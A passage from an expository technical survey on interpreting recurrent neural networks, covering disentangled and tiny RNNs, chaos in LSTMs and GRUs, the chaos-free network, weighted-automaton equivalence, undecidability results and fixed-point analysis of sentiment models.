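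$$h_t^{(k)} = \sigma_h\!\left(W^{(k)}h_{t-1}^{(k)} + U^{(k)}x_t + b^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is whatever squashing function the network uses. A final step combines the groups. With 128 units grouped in pairs, the recurrent matrix has 256 free weights instead of 16,384.

Without the squashing function, each pair retains an input's effect in one of two ways, except in the rare case of a repeated eigenvalue. Real eigenvalues make the effect fade steadily. An eigenvalue of 0.8, for example, gives 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. Complex eigenvalues make the effect oscillate as it fades. If each step shrinks it by a factor of 0.9 and turns it by 60 degrees, it oscillates with a period of six steps, giving 1, 0.45, −0.41, −0.73, −0.33, 0.30 and 0.53. Someone modelling electricity demand or the weather could look for such rhythms directly in the weights.

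With the squashing function put back, how long a unit remembers depends on the data as well as the eigenvalue. In a single tanh unit with eigenvalue 0.8, a small change in the old state is multiplied by 0.8 when the unit's incoming sum is 0, but by only 0.34 when the sum is 1. The eigenvalue therefore gives an upper limit on how long the unit remembers.

The accuracy figures from Cai and colleagues, in per cent, suggest that the split itself does little harm:

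| Task | Plain RNN | Plain RNN in pairs | LSTM | LSTM in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pixels in shuffled order | 90.31 | 93.93 | 94.20 | 94.10 |
| Small colour images, pixel by pixel | 31.80 | 36.37 | 66.35 | 66.40 |
| Type of worm from its movements | 43.33 | 43.59 | 42.82 | 43.59 |

The researchers suggest that the gains over the plain RNN may come partly from the added step that combines the groups. The LSTM version still has gates and multiplications inside each pair, so the good scores in the last column don't mean that anyone can read an LSTM this way.

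### A price on information

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, leave the network free to use all its hidden variables but charge it for doing so. Their networks have five hidden variables, and each has its own small network to update it:

$$z^i_t = (1-w^i_t)\,\tilde z^i_{t-1} + w^i_t\,u^i_t.$$

The small network computes a target u and a weight w, which sets how far the variable moves towards u. The tilde marks a value that has passed through a bottleneck, which multiplies the value by a learned number and adds random noise. Every hidden variable passes through one bottleneck between steps, and every input to an update network passes through another.

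The charge for a channel grows as its output departs from pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the output has mean μ and standard deviation s, the charge is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right).$$

A closed channel transmits only noise and incurs no penalty. Passing on the value 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the sum of the penalties, where β is a number the researchers choose. At β = 0.003, that channel adds about 0.007 per step to the total, so training tends to close it unless it reduces the prediction error by more than that. The analyst can then list the channels that stayed open and plot the few update rules that matter.

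Miller and colleagues first tried this on artificial agents whose rules they knew. The agents chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward drifted over time. One agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the rewards from each option. With a learning rate of 0.3, an average of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a rewarded choice of that option, while the other average does not change. The researchers trained a network to imitate this agent on 1,000 sessions of 500 choices each. Two of the network's five variables stayed open. Their values closely followed the agent's two averages, and each changed only after a choice of the corresponding option.

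The other agent, a form of actor-critic, also kept two variables. One averaged all rewards regardless of the choice, and the other held a preference between the options, which the agent adjusted by comparing each reward with that average. The fitted network again had two open variables, with an open channel from the average to the preference, as in the agent. This is stronger evidence than a good prediction score, because the researchers compared the network's internal structure with the agent's actual structure.

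They then fitted data from 20 rats doing the same task. At β = 0.001, the networks predicted unseen choices about as well as tuned LSTMs and slightly better than the best hand-built model for these data. But the task has only two choices and two outcomes, and the researchers expect that much more complex tasks might need prohibitively large datasets.

### Networks of one to four units

The bluntest restriction is on size. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted GRUs to the choices of individual animals and people. A GRU with one unit follows the rule

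$$h_t = (1-u_t)h_{t-1} + u_t\tanh(a^\top x_t + r_t w h_{t-1} + b),$$

where the gates u and r depend on the input and the old state. The network has both gates and squashing, but it can be drawn in full. In a task with two actions, A and B, and a reward or no reward after each, there are only four possible inputs, and each gives one curve from the old state to the new.

Ji-An and colleagues plot these curves using the log-odds of choosing A. Log-odds of 1 mean a 73 per cent chance of A. If an unrewarded choice of A lowers the log-odds by 0.4, the chance falls to 65 per cent. With a constant learning rate, the change plotted against the current preference would be a straight line, so a bend means that the learning rate varies. The fitted networks had variable learning rates. They also tended to repeat choices, and the strength of this tendency depended on the current preference, which the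 standard models of these tasks had missed.

In the animal tasks, small networks predicted choices best, with two units for two monkeys on a task where the better option sometimes switches and four units for 17 mice on a more complicated task. These GRUs also outperformed more than 30 existing cognitive models, including every model with the same number of changing variables. They have far more adjustable parameters (40 to 80 for one or two units, against 2 to 10 for the cognitive models), but the researchers compared them on choices held out from training.

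Because of its extra parameters, a tiny GRU needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from one subject to outperform the cognitive models, but human experiments often supply only 150 to 200. The researchers reduced this requirement by training a large network on all the subjects and then training each tiny network to match the large network's probabilities. In the mouse task, the number of choices needed fell from 3,000 to 350.

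The best-fitting networks were larger for people, with 5 to 20 units on three human tasks that had more actions or finer-grained rewards. Networks of two to four units still outperformed cognitive models of the same dimension, but an analyst who chooses one to get a readable plot loses some accuracy. So a gated network is easy to read at one unit but becomes hard to read well before it reaches the size of an ordinary LSTM.

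Training can also optimise a network's size. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a genetic algorithm that searches networks of different sizes for the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The resulting networks are small enough for mathematical proofs of their accuracy on every possible test string. Such proofs come close to a full account of a network and are rarer than convincing plots. The drawback is that the method has to search over whole architectures instead of using the usual gradient descent.

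### When a readable network is the wrong explanation

Ji-An and colleagues also tested their method on simulated agents. Their tiny GRUs predicted the agents' choices as accurately as the rules that had generated those choices did, and the best GRU had the same number of variables as the true rule. Like the disentangled networks' successes, this is good evidence that these designs work for simple agents. But all these agents had few variables, and the designs favour few variables, so the tests don't show how often a readable network would make a complicated process look simple.

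Recording more choices would also not reveal which variables an animal's brain stores, because different sets of variables can produce the same behavior. Suppose one Q-learning agent values the left option at 0.6 and the right at 0.2, while another stores the sum of these values, 0.8, and their difference, 0.4. After a rewarded left choice, the first agent updates its left value to 0.72, and the second updates the sum to 0.92 and the difference to 0.52. The two agents always choose with the same probabilities. A disentangled network will tend to learn the first version because each variable needs less information for its update. That is a reason to prefer the first version as a description, but the brain could use either.

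Different values of β can also produce networks that are all readable but describe the same animal differently. Miller and colleagues show three networks fitted to one rat. At β = 0.03, the network has a single variable, which mixes seeking reward with repeating past choices. At 0.01, it also has a second, slower variable that deals only with repetition, but the first variable still shows a similar tendency to repeat. At 0.003, it has a third, very slow variable that alters how the other two are updated. The best hand-built model of these data also has a slow component, but it acts directly on the choice. The researchers say their method does not guarantee finding the true mechanism.

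Even weights close to the truth can produce the wrong reading. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues generated data from an RNN that contained only complex memory patterns, each built on repeated eigenvalues. The fitted recurrent matrix could approach the true one, but the patterns they read from it were still mostly the simple kinds. A small matrix shows how this can happen:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

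The matrix has 0.5 as a repeated eigenvalue. Changing the lower-left entry from 0 to 0.0001 gives two separate eigenvalues, 0.51 and 0.49, and changing it to −0.0001 gives a complex pair. An error far too small to affect the predictions much can therefore turn one kind of pattern into another.

The Lorenz result needs a similar qualification. The Lorenz equations contain products of variables and no ReLUs, so the almost-linear network recovered the pattern of the motion but not the equations behind it. The pattern may be enough for someone who wants to know which cycles the system contains.

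Richer data can rule out some wrong explanations. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained RNNs to reproduce the full spread of responses in a cognitive task, including characteristic errors. These networks predicted features of neural recordings that networks fitted to a few summary statistics, or trained simply to do the task well, did not. Miller and colleagues propose a more direct check, which is to set one hidden variable to zero, predict how behaviour should change, and compare that prediction with the result of an experiment that silences the corresponding activity in the brain.

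Ji-An, Benna and Mattar also applied their method to artificial agents that had learned how to learn from rewards. A tiny network that copies such an agent's choices is still only a hypothesis about how the agent works. But this hypothesis is much easier to check than one about a rat, because the agent is itself a neural network, and researchers can inspect and alter all its weights and hidden states.

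## What mathematics says about gates, nonlinearity and analysis

A network's weights specify its update rule exactly, but knowing them may not be enough to predict the hidden state many steps later or to decide whether the network will ever produce a certain output. The first problem belongs to dynamics, the study of what happens when the same update repeats many times. The second belongs to computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer.

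### Chaos in LSTMs and GRUs

When a network receives no input, each hidden state depends only on the one before. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and that no trajectory leaves. The simplest attractors are a single fixed point and a cycle. In a chaotic system, trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially fast but stay within a bounded region. The attractor of such a system is often a fractal, with similar structure at every magnification. Mathematicians call a fractal attractor a strange attractor.

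The one-unit ReLU network introduced earlier, with the update $z_t = 2z_{t-1} - 4\max(0, z_{t-1}) + 0.5$, is chaotic. Its slope is 2 below zero and −2 above, so the gap between two states doubles at each step while they are on the same side of zero. At that rate, a gap of one ten-millionth grows to about 0.4 in 22 steps. Someone who knows the state to seven decimal places can therefore predict only about twenty steps ahead. Chaos limits long-range forecasts from approximate states, but it doesn't prevent an analyst from knowing the mechanism, which here is a single equation.

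Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, found a strange attractor in an LSTM with two units. They drew its recurrent weights at random, rounded them to whole numbers between −9 and 6, and set all biases and inputs to zero. Then they made 100,000 copies of one starting state and shifted each entry of each copy by at most one ten-millionth. After 200 steps the copies covered essentially the whole attractor. Two trajectories that started this close together on the attractor separated after about 50 steps. A gap that grows from one ten-millionth to about 1 in 50 steps widens by roughly 38 per cent a step on average. A two-unit GRU can also have a strange attractor.

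These weights are much larger than those normally used to start training, so Laurent and von Brecht also examined a trained LSTM. It had 228 units and had learned to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of English text. They set its inputs to zero and started it from two states that differed by at most one ten-millionth in each entry. The trajectories stayed close at first, then diverged and moved irregularly for the rest of the 1,600 steps shown.

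On real text, however, two trajectories of the same LSTM that started far apart came together after about 70 words, because the words drove the state more strongly than its own past did. This helps an analyst because the network's state on real text then depends almost entirely on the recent words. It also weakens Kolen's objection to extracting automata, which rested on a network without input whose neighbouring states drifted apart. But the evidence is one hidden unit's values along one pair of trajectories in one network. And with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^280 possible 70-word texts, too many to list.

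### A gated network without chaos

Laurent and von Brecht then designed a gated network that is never chaotic in the absence of input. They called it the chaos-free network (CFN):

$$h_t = \theta_t \odot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \odot \tanh(Wx_t).$$

Here θ is a forget gate and η an input gate. Both are sigmoids of the old hidden state and the new input, as in an LSTM.

The proof is short. Without input, the second term is zero, and each unit follows

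$$h_t(i) = \theta_t(i)\,\tanh(h_{t-1}(i)).$$

The tanh never makes a number larger in size, and a sigmoid is always below 1, so every value shrinks at every step. The gates also cannot approach 1, which would let the shrinking stall. After the first step, all hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so the sum that enters each forget gate stays below some number C, and no gate can exceed σ(C), which is less than 1. Over k further steps, the size of each value is multiplied by at most σ(C)^k, which tends to zero. If no forget gate exceeds 0.9, for example, every value falls below a hundredth of its original size within 44 steps.

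The argument fails for an LSTM because the candidate, $\tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$, includes the old hidden state. An LSTM can therefore keep writing new content to its cell indefinitely without input. The CFN still has a tanh, state-dependent gates and products of changing signals, and lacks only a way for the hidden state to generate new content.

With input, Laurent and von Brecht prove a bound on each unit:

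$$|h_{T+k}(i)| \le \Theta^k\,|h_T(i)| + \frac{H}{1-\Theta}\,\max_t |(Wx_t)(i)|.$$

Θ and H are the largest values that the unit's forget and input gates take between steps T and T + k, and the maximum runs over the same steps. Suppose Θ is 0.8, H is 0.5 and the unit's input never exceeds 0.02. A hidden value of 0.9 must then fall to 0.15 or less within ten steps. So when a unit is strongly active and its forget gate has stayed well below 1, an analyst can look for the cause among its recent inputs. The bound doesn't show how much each of those inputs contributed, because earlier words still influence the gates.

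The fading can be slow. Laurent and von Brecht gave a trained two-layer CFN 1,000 words and then no further input. The slowest units in the first layer kept information for 10 to 20 steps, and those in the second layer for about 100.

They used perplexity to measure how much worse the simpler design performed. Perplexity expresses how hard the text is to predict as a number of equally likely choices for each word, so lower is better. Dropout, in the table, is a training method that randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting.

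| Test | Parameters | LSTM | CFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 5 million | 105.1 | 106.3 |
| Text8, word by word | 46.4 million | 139.9 | 142.0 |
| Penn Treebank with dropout | 20 million | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Penn Treebank with dropout | 50 million | 71.8 | 72.2 |

The LSTM is ahead every time, but only slightly. The gap in the first row is 0.016 bits per word. A plain RNN of the same size, trained by other researchers, scored 122.9. This test therefore does separate architectures, unlike the character-level Text8 test, where they all tied. Being able to behave chaotically evidently does little to help a network predict words. Laurent and von Brecht leave open whether the CFN would do as well on tasks that need longer memory.

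Their guarantee against chaos also has a gap. Suppose a constant input fixes $\tanh(Wx)$ at some vector c, and the biases hold the forget gates near zero. The update is then nearly

$$h_t = c \odot \sigma(U h_{t-1} + b),$$

which is a plain RNN with a sigmoid in place of the tanh, and plain RNNs can be chaotic. The state now generates new content through the input gate. So the CFN is provably calm without input, a condition that a language model hardly ever meets, while its behaviour on text is still a matter for experiment, as it is for the LSTM.

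### What each gate does when the weights are random

Physicists can study large networks by drawing the weights at random and calculating what almost all such networks have in common. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) applies this method to the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the old state alters the new one. Changes along directions with eigenvalues below 1 in size die out, and those with eigenvalues above 1 grow. An eigenvalue very close to 1 gives a slow mode, a direction along which the network retains a change for a long time.

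The calculation is easy to follow for an LSTM whose state is close to zero and which receives no input. There tanh(c) is almost equal to c, and each gate is close to the constant set by its bias. The cell's update becomes

$$c_t \approx (f\,I + i\,o\,W_g)\,c_{t-1},$$

where I is the identity matrix. If the entries of $W_g$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $a/\sqrt{N}$, its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius a when the number of units N is large. The largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is then about $f + ioa$, and the state returns to zero if

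$$f + i\,o\,a < 1.$$

With all biases at zero, every gate equals 0.5 and the condition is a < 2. Raising the forget gate's bias to 1 increases that gate's value to 0.73 and lowers the limit on a to about 1.08. The higher bias lengthens the network's memory, but small disturbances start to grow at smaller recurrent weights.

When the state is away from zero, the gates vary with it. Can and colleagues show that the LSTM's forget gate and the GRU's update gate then produce slow modes. If the forget gates respond strongly to the hidden state, each is nearly 0 or nearly 1 at any moment, and a cell whose gate is near 1 keeps its value. The LSTM's input and output gates and the GRU's reset gate mainly set the size of the largest eigenvalue, and so the network's stability.

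The GRU's update gate has another convenient property. If z is the fraction of the old state that it keeps, a fixed point must satisfy

$$h = z\,h + (1-z)\,\tilde h,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the candidate. Subtracting zh from both sides and dividing by 1 − z leaves $h = \tilde h$. The update gate therefore can't create, move or remove a fixed point, though it changes how fast the state approaches or leaves one. An analyst who wants only the fixed points can ignore it.

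Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, extend the analysis to a continuous-time network similar to the GRU. If its update gates act as switches, the network can hold information along many directions for long periods without fine-tuned weights. In the simplest case, the connection strength at which chaos begins rises from 2 to about 6.2. The network's other gate, which scales each unit's output, controls how many dimensions the activity occupies. It can also allow a constant input to push a stable network into strong chaos at some connection strengths, whereas text input made the trained LSTM's activity more orderly.

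For very small GRUs, researchers can list the possible behaviours instead of relying on a statistical theory. In *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019) show that a one-unit GRU in continuous time has either one stable state or two, apart from a borderline case. With two stable states, it can store one bit. They found two-unit GRUs with as many as 11 fixed points, including one that could serve as a five-state machine, and others that oscillate. None was chaotic, because a smooth continuous-time system with two variables and no input cannot be. Real GRUs update in discrete steps, which can produce behaviour that the continuous-time version lacks. For example, the two-unit GRU of Laurent and von Brecht has a strange attractor.

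Training can also move a network away from what the random theory predicts. Laurent and von Brecht started their 228-unit LSTM with weights spread evenly between −0.07 and 0.07, a forget bias of 1 and an input bias of −1. In a network of this size, these weights give an a of about 0.61. The sum $f + ioa$ is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5 × 0.61, or 0.81, so before training and without input the state should have settled near zero. After training, the network was chaotic. Can and colleagues acknowledge that dynamical properties change during training. Their theory assumes that the weights are independent of the states the network visits, but training adjusts the weights in response to those states.

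### The ISAN as a weighted automaton

Some questions about an ISAN have exact answers for any weights, trained or random, because the network is a weighted finite automaton in disguise. Such an automaton has a starting vector α, a final vector η and one matrix $M_x$ for each symbol. On a text of t symbols, its output is the number

$$\eta^\top M_{x_t}\cdots M_{x_2}M_{x_1}\alpha.$$

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that these automata compute the same functions as linear networks whose input symbols select the matrix, with one automaton state for each hidden unit. Their networks have no added vectors, but the ISAN's vectors fit in if we attach a constant 1 to the hidden state:

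$$\begin{pmatrix}h_t\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}W_{x_t} & b_{x_t}\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_{t-1}\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the two-unit network that read "a b a" earlier, the matrices are

$$M_a = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_b = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

They take (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1), then to (0, 2, 1), and then to (1, 2, 1), which matches the earlier hidden states. The readout is affine, so the final vector contains a logit's weights and its constant. Each logit of the 216-unit text model is therefore the output of a weighted automaton with 217 states.

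Ordinary finite automata are the special case in which every number is 0 or 1. Take a machine that checks whether a string of a's and b's contains two a's in a row. Its states are "no a just before", "one a just before" and "pair found". As in the bracket counter, the position of a 1 marks the current state. Each column of a symbol's matrix has a single 1, in the row of the state that comes next:

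$$M_a = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_b = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 starts in the first place. As the network reads the string "b a a", the 1 stays there after "b", moves to the second place after the first "a", and moves to the third after the second "a". The readout checks the third place, where a 1 means that the pair has occurred. We can write the matrices for any other finite automaton in the same way.

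This connection gives an analyst a fast test of whether two ISANs compute the same thing on every possible text. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) describes the procedure, which goes back to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. It treats the two networks as one larger network whose readout is the difference between their outputs. Starting from the initial state, it applies each symbol's matrix to the vectors it has kept, and keeps each new vector that is not a linear combination of them. If the combined state has n dimensions, the procedure stops after keeping at most n vectors. Every state the combined network can reach is a linear combination of those vectors, so if the difference is zero on each of them, it is zero on every text.

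Two tiny networks illustrate the test. One tracks whether it has read an even or odd number of b's by swapping its two values at each "b", and outputs the first value minus the second. The other has a single value, which it outputs, and changes its sign at each "b". Neither network changes at "a". Their combined values start at (1, 0, 1), a "b" takes them to (0, 1, −1), and another "b" takes them back. The difference between the outputs is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 on the first vector and 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 on the second. No other vectors can occur, so the networks agree on strings of any length.

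For two copies of the text model's architecture, the combined automaton has 434 states, and the test needs on the order of two billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in seconds if rounding is not a problem. If the networks differ, the procedure returns a text of at most 433 characters on which their outputs differ. The test still works with the softmax at the end, because two networks give the same probabilities exactly when the differences between logits are the same in both, and those differences are also linear readouts.

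The same algebra finds the smallest equivalent automaton. Kiefer's procedure discards the directions that no text can reach, then those that can never affect the output. Any two smallest versions differ only by a change of coordinates. An analyst would want this reduction for the bracket network, which uses only 24 of its 35 dimensions. But training leaves small errors in the weights, and an exact procedure has to treat even slight activity in an unnecessary dimension as real. The smallest version may also be unreadable. If the text model has no redundant dimensions, minimisation returns 27 large matrices that are no easier to understand than the originals.

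### Questions about ReLU networks that no algorithm can answer

An undecidable problem is one for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, in which the task is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is undecidable whether two ReLU RNNs with rational weights and a softmax output are equivalent.

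Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that RNNs can simulate any computer program if their units clip values to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs can do this clipping, because max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1) equals 0 when v is below 0, v when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Chen and colleagues build on this theorem to construct, for any program, a ReLU RNN that carries out one step of the program for each symbol it reads. The difference between two of the network's units is 1 at the step when the program halts and 0 at every other step. They use this difference as the logit for "end of text" and give the only other symbol, "a", a logit of 0.

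If the program never halts, the network gives both symbols a probability of one half at every step, just like a network with no hidden units. If the program halts, the probability of "end of text" rises to 0.73 at that step. An algorithm that could always tell whether these two networks are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem. Minimisation is undecidable for the same reason, since the larger network can be reduced to zero hidden units exactly when the program never halts.

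An ISAN's reachable states lie in a space spanned by a few vectors, so a linear readout that is zero on those vectors is zero on every reachable state. With ReLUs, a finite set of checks no longer covers all texts, because a ReLU doesn't preserve linear combinations of vectors.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that it is undecidable whether a weighted automaton and a ReLU RNN language model are equivalent, so no algorithm can always confirm that an extracted automaton matches its network. It also shows that if the network's probabilities over all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to any string. The algorithm lists strings until the rest have too little probability to matter. But the problem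 is NP-hard even for a finite set of strings, so no known method is fast in every case.

Attribution is also computationally hard. Shapley values divide an output among the inputs by averaging how much revealing each input changes the output, over all possible orders of revealing them. In the interventional version, random symbols stand in for inputs not yet revealed. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that computing these shares is NP-hard for ReLU RNNs that answer yes or no, even if the random symbols are independent. The shares always add up to the output on the given text minus the average output on random texts. If no counts as 0 and yes as 1, and the network answers no on the given text, then shares that add up to zero mean that the average is also zero and the network never answers yes. A fast way to compute the shares would therefore be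 a fast way to determine whether the network ever answers yes, which is itself NP-hard.

None of these proofs covers LSTMs. Chen and colleagues suggest that more complicated networks are likely to be at least as hard, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability* leaves LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

### Questions about the ISAN that no algorithm can answer

An ISAN's linear algebra helps with questions about equality but not with all questions about thresholds. Suppose we want to know whether any text will push the logit for "q" above 5. The logit may be below 5 on every vector in the spanning set and still exceed 5 on a combination of them, so the equivalence test can't answer this question.

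No other method works for every ISAN either. A probabilistic finite automaton is a weighted automaton whose matrices hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and an ISAN can reproduce any such automaton. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) shows that no algorithm can always decide whether some string takes the acceptance probability past a given threshold. The question about "q" is therefore also undecidable for ISANs in general. Whether a network might do something harmful on a rare input is a question of this kind.

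Another undecidable problem concerns growth. The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the fastest average growth per step that any sequence of them can produce. Two matrices show why an analyst can't work it out by looking at each one separately:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying either matrix twice in a row turns every vector into zero. Alternating the two quadruples one entry every two steps, so the joint spectral radius is 2. In an ISAN with these matrices, the input "aaaa" would erase the hidden state and "abab" would make it explode. In 2000, Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a finite set of matrices with rational entries has a joint spectral radius above 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* reports their result and shows that the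 problem remains undecidable for just two matrices with only positive entries.

The undecidability matters less in practice than it sounds. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system is 1* (2022) points out that an algorithm can approximate the joint spectral radius as closely as we like. If the true value is 1.01 or 0.99, a good enough approximation will show which side of 1 it is on. This fails only when the value is exactly 1, but networks with perfect memory have exactly that value. The zero-one matrices of a finite automaton neither shrink nor enlarge the state, which is why the automaton can remember indefinitely. For matrices of nonnegative whole numbers like these, *Efficient algorithms for deciding the type of growth of products of integer matrices* shows how to decide whether the products stay bounded when the radius is 1.

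### From theorems to a particular trained network

If a theorem proves that an algorithm works for every ISAN, the algorithm works for any ISAN someone trains. An undecidability theorem is weaker evidence about a trained network, because it guarantees only that any given algorithm fails on some networks in the class. Chen and colleagues build such networks by hand to imitate a computer program. The one-unit network whose 75 per cent accuracy we derived earlier is an ISAN, and we could say exactly when it fails, even though no algorithm can answer every such question for all ISANs.

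Simulating a program also requires numbers with unlimited precision, because the network stores the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Real networks round these values. The 228-unit LSTM has 456 hidden and cell values, and if each takes up 32 bits, it has at most 2^14,592 states. It is therefore a finite automaton, even if it behaves like a counter, and every question about its outputs is decidable in principle. But there are far too many states to search, so rounding removes the undecidability without making the network easier to analyse. The NP-hardness results are more relevant here because they concern how the work grows with the size of the problem.

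Chen and colleagues made one attempt to connect their theorems with training. They describe a two-layer ReLU network that assigns about 15 per cent of its probability to texts that never end. If the training data consist of the single string "a", the gradient at the network's weights is exactly zero, so training wouldn't correct the fault. But they chose the weights themselves, and the example doesn't show that training from an ordinary random start would reach them.

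Hardness results also concern exact answers that hold for every text, but an analyst may need less. Running any RNN on 10,000 random strings gives its accuracy to within about one percentage point. This measures the accuracy without explaining it from the weights, and it could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million strings. An explanation of one trained network can do better if training has found an orderly solution, and the theorems do not rule that out for LSTMs or any other architecture.

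## Analysing trained LSTMs and GRUs through fixed points

An analyst can look for evidence that training has produced an orderly solution by finding the network's fixed points, which are states that its update rule leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed that an RNN's fixed points, and its behaviour close to them, can explain how it performs its task. The method works on any architecture, including LSTMs and GRUs, because it needs only the update rule and its derivatives. For an LSTM, the state must include both the memory cell and the hidden state.

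### Finding the fixed points

The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold the input constant, usually at zero, and measure how fast the state moves by $q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert F(h,0) - h\rVert^2$. Here F is the network's update and N is the number of units.
2. Start from many hidden states that the network visited on real examples, and reduce q by gradient descent. The weights stay fixed and only h changes.
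3. Keep every state where q falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each of these states, find its eigenvalues λ, and convert each one into a time constant, $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$.

If the magnitude of λ is below 1, τ is the number of steps a small change takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

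A network with one unit is enough to try this out:

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

With no input, the network has fixed points at −0.859, 0 and 0.859. Gradient descent on q leads from 0.5, where q is 0.018, up to 0.859, and from 0.2 down to 0. Running the network from 0.2 would never lead to 0, because the slope of the update at 0 is 1.5 and any displacement from 0 grows. Minimising q therefore finds unstable fixed points that simulation would miss.

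At the two outer points the slope is 0.39, so the time constant is about one step. If something pushes the state from 0.859 to 0.959, the linear approximation predicts 0.898 for the next step, and the true value is 0.893. The unit returns quickly to whichever outer point is nearer, so it can store one bit.

To store a running score, a network needs a line attractor, which is a continuous row of fixed points that each have one eigenvalue close to 1. A state off the line soon returns to it, but a state on the line stays where the inputs left it.

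The analyst has to choose which input to use, because different inputs can give different fixed points. A later application, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, mostly holds the input at its value during a given period of the task. The analyst also has to choose a speed threshold. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, which uses a slightly different measure of speed, counts a state as slow below 0.01 and as fixed below 0.0001.

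The method has only partial mathematical support. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which says that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation close to a fixed point with no eigenvalue of size exactly 1. An ideal line attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Smith and colleagues report that this has not caused major problems in practice, but that the method is not guaranteed to succeed.

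### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify text as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain RNNs and update gate RNNs (UGRNNs), which use a single gate to control how much of the old state to keep. Their data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

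Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its individual units seemed impossible to interpret, so they studied all the units together with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. An untrained LSTM's states spread over many more directions.

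When Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed the input, the sentiment network's state nearly stopped changing within a few steps, unlike the state of the chaotic word-predicting LSTM that Laurent and von Brecht studied. The states the sentiment network uses must therefore lie close to fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 fixed points for each architecture using a threshold of 10^−8, and other thresholds gave similar results. The points lay along a single curve that lined up with the readout, so each position on the curve corresponds to a sentiment score.

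The slowest mode at these points had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (roughly, words). The next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest were shorter. With a time constant of 1,000, 84 per cent of the first word's effect remains at the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words. With a time constant of 100, 17 per cent remains, and with 10, almost none remains.

An eigenvalue tells the analyst how long a mode lasts, but not which inputs it stores or where. Two sets of eigenvectors supply this information. Take a linear network with two units and the recurrent matrix

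$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvalue is 1, so the network can hold information indefinitely. The matching right eigenvector, (1, 0), is the direction in which it stores that information, and the left eigenvector, (1, 1), measures how much of an input the network keeps. The input (0, 1) has a dot product of 1 with the left eigenvector, and it moves through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) towards (1, 0). The input (1, −1) has a dot product of 0, so it decays through (0.5, −0.5) and (0.25, −0.25) towards zero.

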